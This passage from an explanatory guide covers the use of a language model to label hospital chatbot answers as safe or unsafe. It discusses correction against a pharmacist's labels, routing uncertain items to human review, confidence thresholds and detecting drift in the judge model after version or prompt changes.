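Both methods estimate the share of answers that this pharmacist would mark unsafe. Suppose the pharmacist wrongly believes a certain combination is harmless, and 3 per cent of all answers recommend it. The corrected rate will be about three points too low, no matter how many answers the pharmacist labels. If the model flags those answers, the correction will remove its flags from the total as false alarms.

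The pharmacist's mistakes also remain, and they inflate the rate when unsafe answers are rare, as in the earlier example where 12.5 per cent became 20 per cent.

Lee and colleagues openly treat human evaluation as the truth, as does Kim. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) adds that an item may not contain the information the label requires. If a definition depends on crowd size and the text does not give it, even an expert cannot assign a reliable label. Similarly, a pharmacist cannot tell whether an answer is safe if that depends on a dose the answer never mentions.

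### When every answer needs its own label

With a corrected rate, the hospital can estimate that roughly 1,060 of the 5,000 answers are unsafe, but it can't identify which ones. To withdraw the unsafe answers, it needs a label for each answer, and the pharmacist can help most by reviewing the answers that the model is most likely to have mislabeled.

The pharmacist could check the 1,000 answers that the model flagged in about 50 hours, and would probably clear a third of them. The more dangerous errors are among the 4,000 answers that the model passed, of which about 390 are unsafe. Reading all 4,000 would take 200 hours. In 20 hours, the pharmacist could read 400 chosen at random and would find about 39 unsafe ones. But if 40 per cent of the unsafe answers were among the 400 passed answers on which the model was least confident, the pharmacist could read those instead and find about 156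 in the same time.

The hospital can measure the model's confidence by asking the model for it, looking at the probability the model gave to its chosen label, or checking whether the label changes when the prompt is reworded. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, combines signals of this kind in a simple classifier that predicts whether the model is wrong. It then decides whether to refer an item to a person by weighing the harm of an error against the effort of a review. If the hospital would do up to 50 reviews to avoid one missed danger, it should refer any "safe" label with more than a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. About 10 per cent of the "safe" labels are wrong, so it might have to refer most of them, in which case it needs a better model.

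Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept a language model's label only when its confidence is high enough to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. They start with cheap models and pass uncertain items to stronger ones. On chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80 per cent agreement. Their method guaranteed more than 80 per cent agreement while labelling almost 80 per cent of the items.

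A model can meet a guarantee about agreement and still miss a large share of the unsafe answers. Suppose the hospital's model is confident on 60 of the 100 test answers and agrees with the pharmacist on 59 of those. If only four of the 60 are unsafe and the model's one error is on one of them, it has missed a quarter of the unsafe answers on which it was confident. The hospital should check sensitivity among the confident answers separately, which will take more than 100 labels.

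Even a little review can help if it goes to the right items. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which labels items for online shops, found that accuracy rose steeply with the first small amount of human review. The failures were concentrated in subjective rules, the equivalent of "safe with monitoring". *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) suggests also using the expert's comments on difficult cases to improve the model's instructions. The expert's answers on those cases then count as development answers.

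The hospital should decide before it starts which answers to refer to the pharmacist, who should label them without seeing the model's labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends using two blinded reviewers for each referred item and publishing how often they overturn the model. With one pharmacist, the hospital can't provide a second reviewer, but it can still do the blinding and publish the count.

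Referred answers are harder than average, so the hospital must not add them to the random sample when it estimates a rate. In the example above, 39 per cent of the referred answers (156 of 400) were unsafe, nearly twice the estimated rate for all answers. The pharmacist should also keep labelling a few random answers that the model labelled confidently, because nothing else would reveal its mistakes on them.

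### When to test again

A change of model, prompt or kind of answer calls for a new check, as noted earlier, but not always for new labels.

| What changes | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|
| The labelling model's version, or its prompt | Run the new version on the 100 answers the pharmacist has already labelled, if nobody used them to choose or tune it |
| The AI system that writes the answers, or the kind of question | Have the pharmacist label a new random sample |
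| The hospital's rule for what counts as safe | Have the pharmacist relabel under the new rule, revise the prompt and test on new answers |

Even a minor version update can greatly change a model's behaviour. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that scored proposals and selected the top 30 per cent. This changed 59 per cent of the selection, and the new version gave 93 per cent of proposals the same score. A new prompt calls for the same caution, since *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* found that the judge's labels for individual items remained unreliable even with balanced examples in the prompt.

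A provider may also update a model without telling its users. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system it judges. The hospital can do a simple version of this by rerunning the model on the same 100 answers every month. Suppose the share of new answers marked unsafe rises from 20 to 28 per cent. If the model still flags the same 18 of the 100 old answers, the new answers have probably changed. If it now flags 26 of the 100, the model has changed.

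A model that keeps giving the same labels on old answers may still disagree with the pharmacist on new ones. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a loss of agreement, which can happen even with an unchanged judge when users start asking different things or the policy changes. In its experiments, repeatedly revising the prompt could restore the lost performance, but the benefit and the cost depended on the model and on when the prompt was revised.

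To notice such drift, the hospital needs new labels from the pharmacist at regular intervals. Labelling 50 randomly chosen answers takes two and a half hours and would probably reveal a fall in agreement from 86 to 65 per cent, but not a fall to 80. If the pharmacist labels ten answers a week, the hospital will have those 50 labels in five weeks. It can also add them to the correction if neither the model nor the answers have changed in the meantime.
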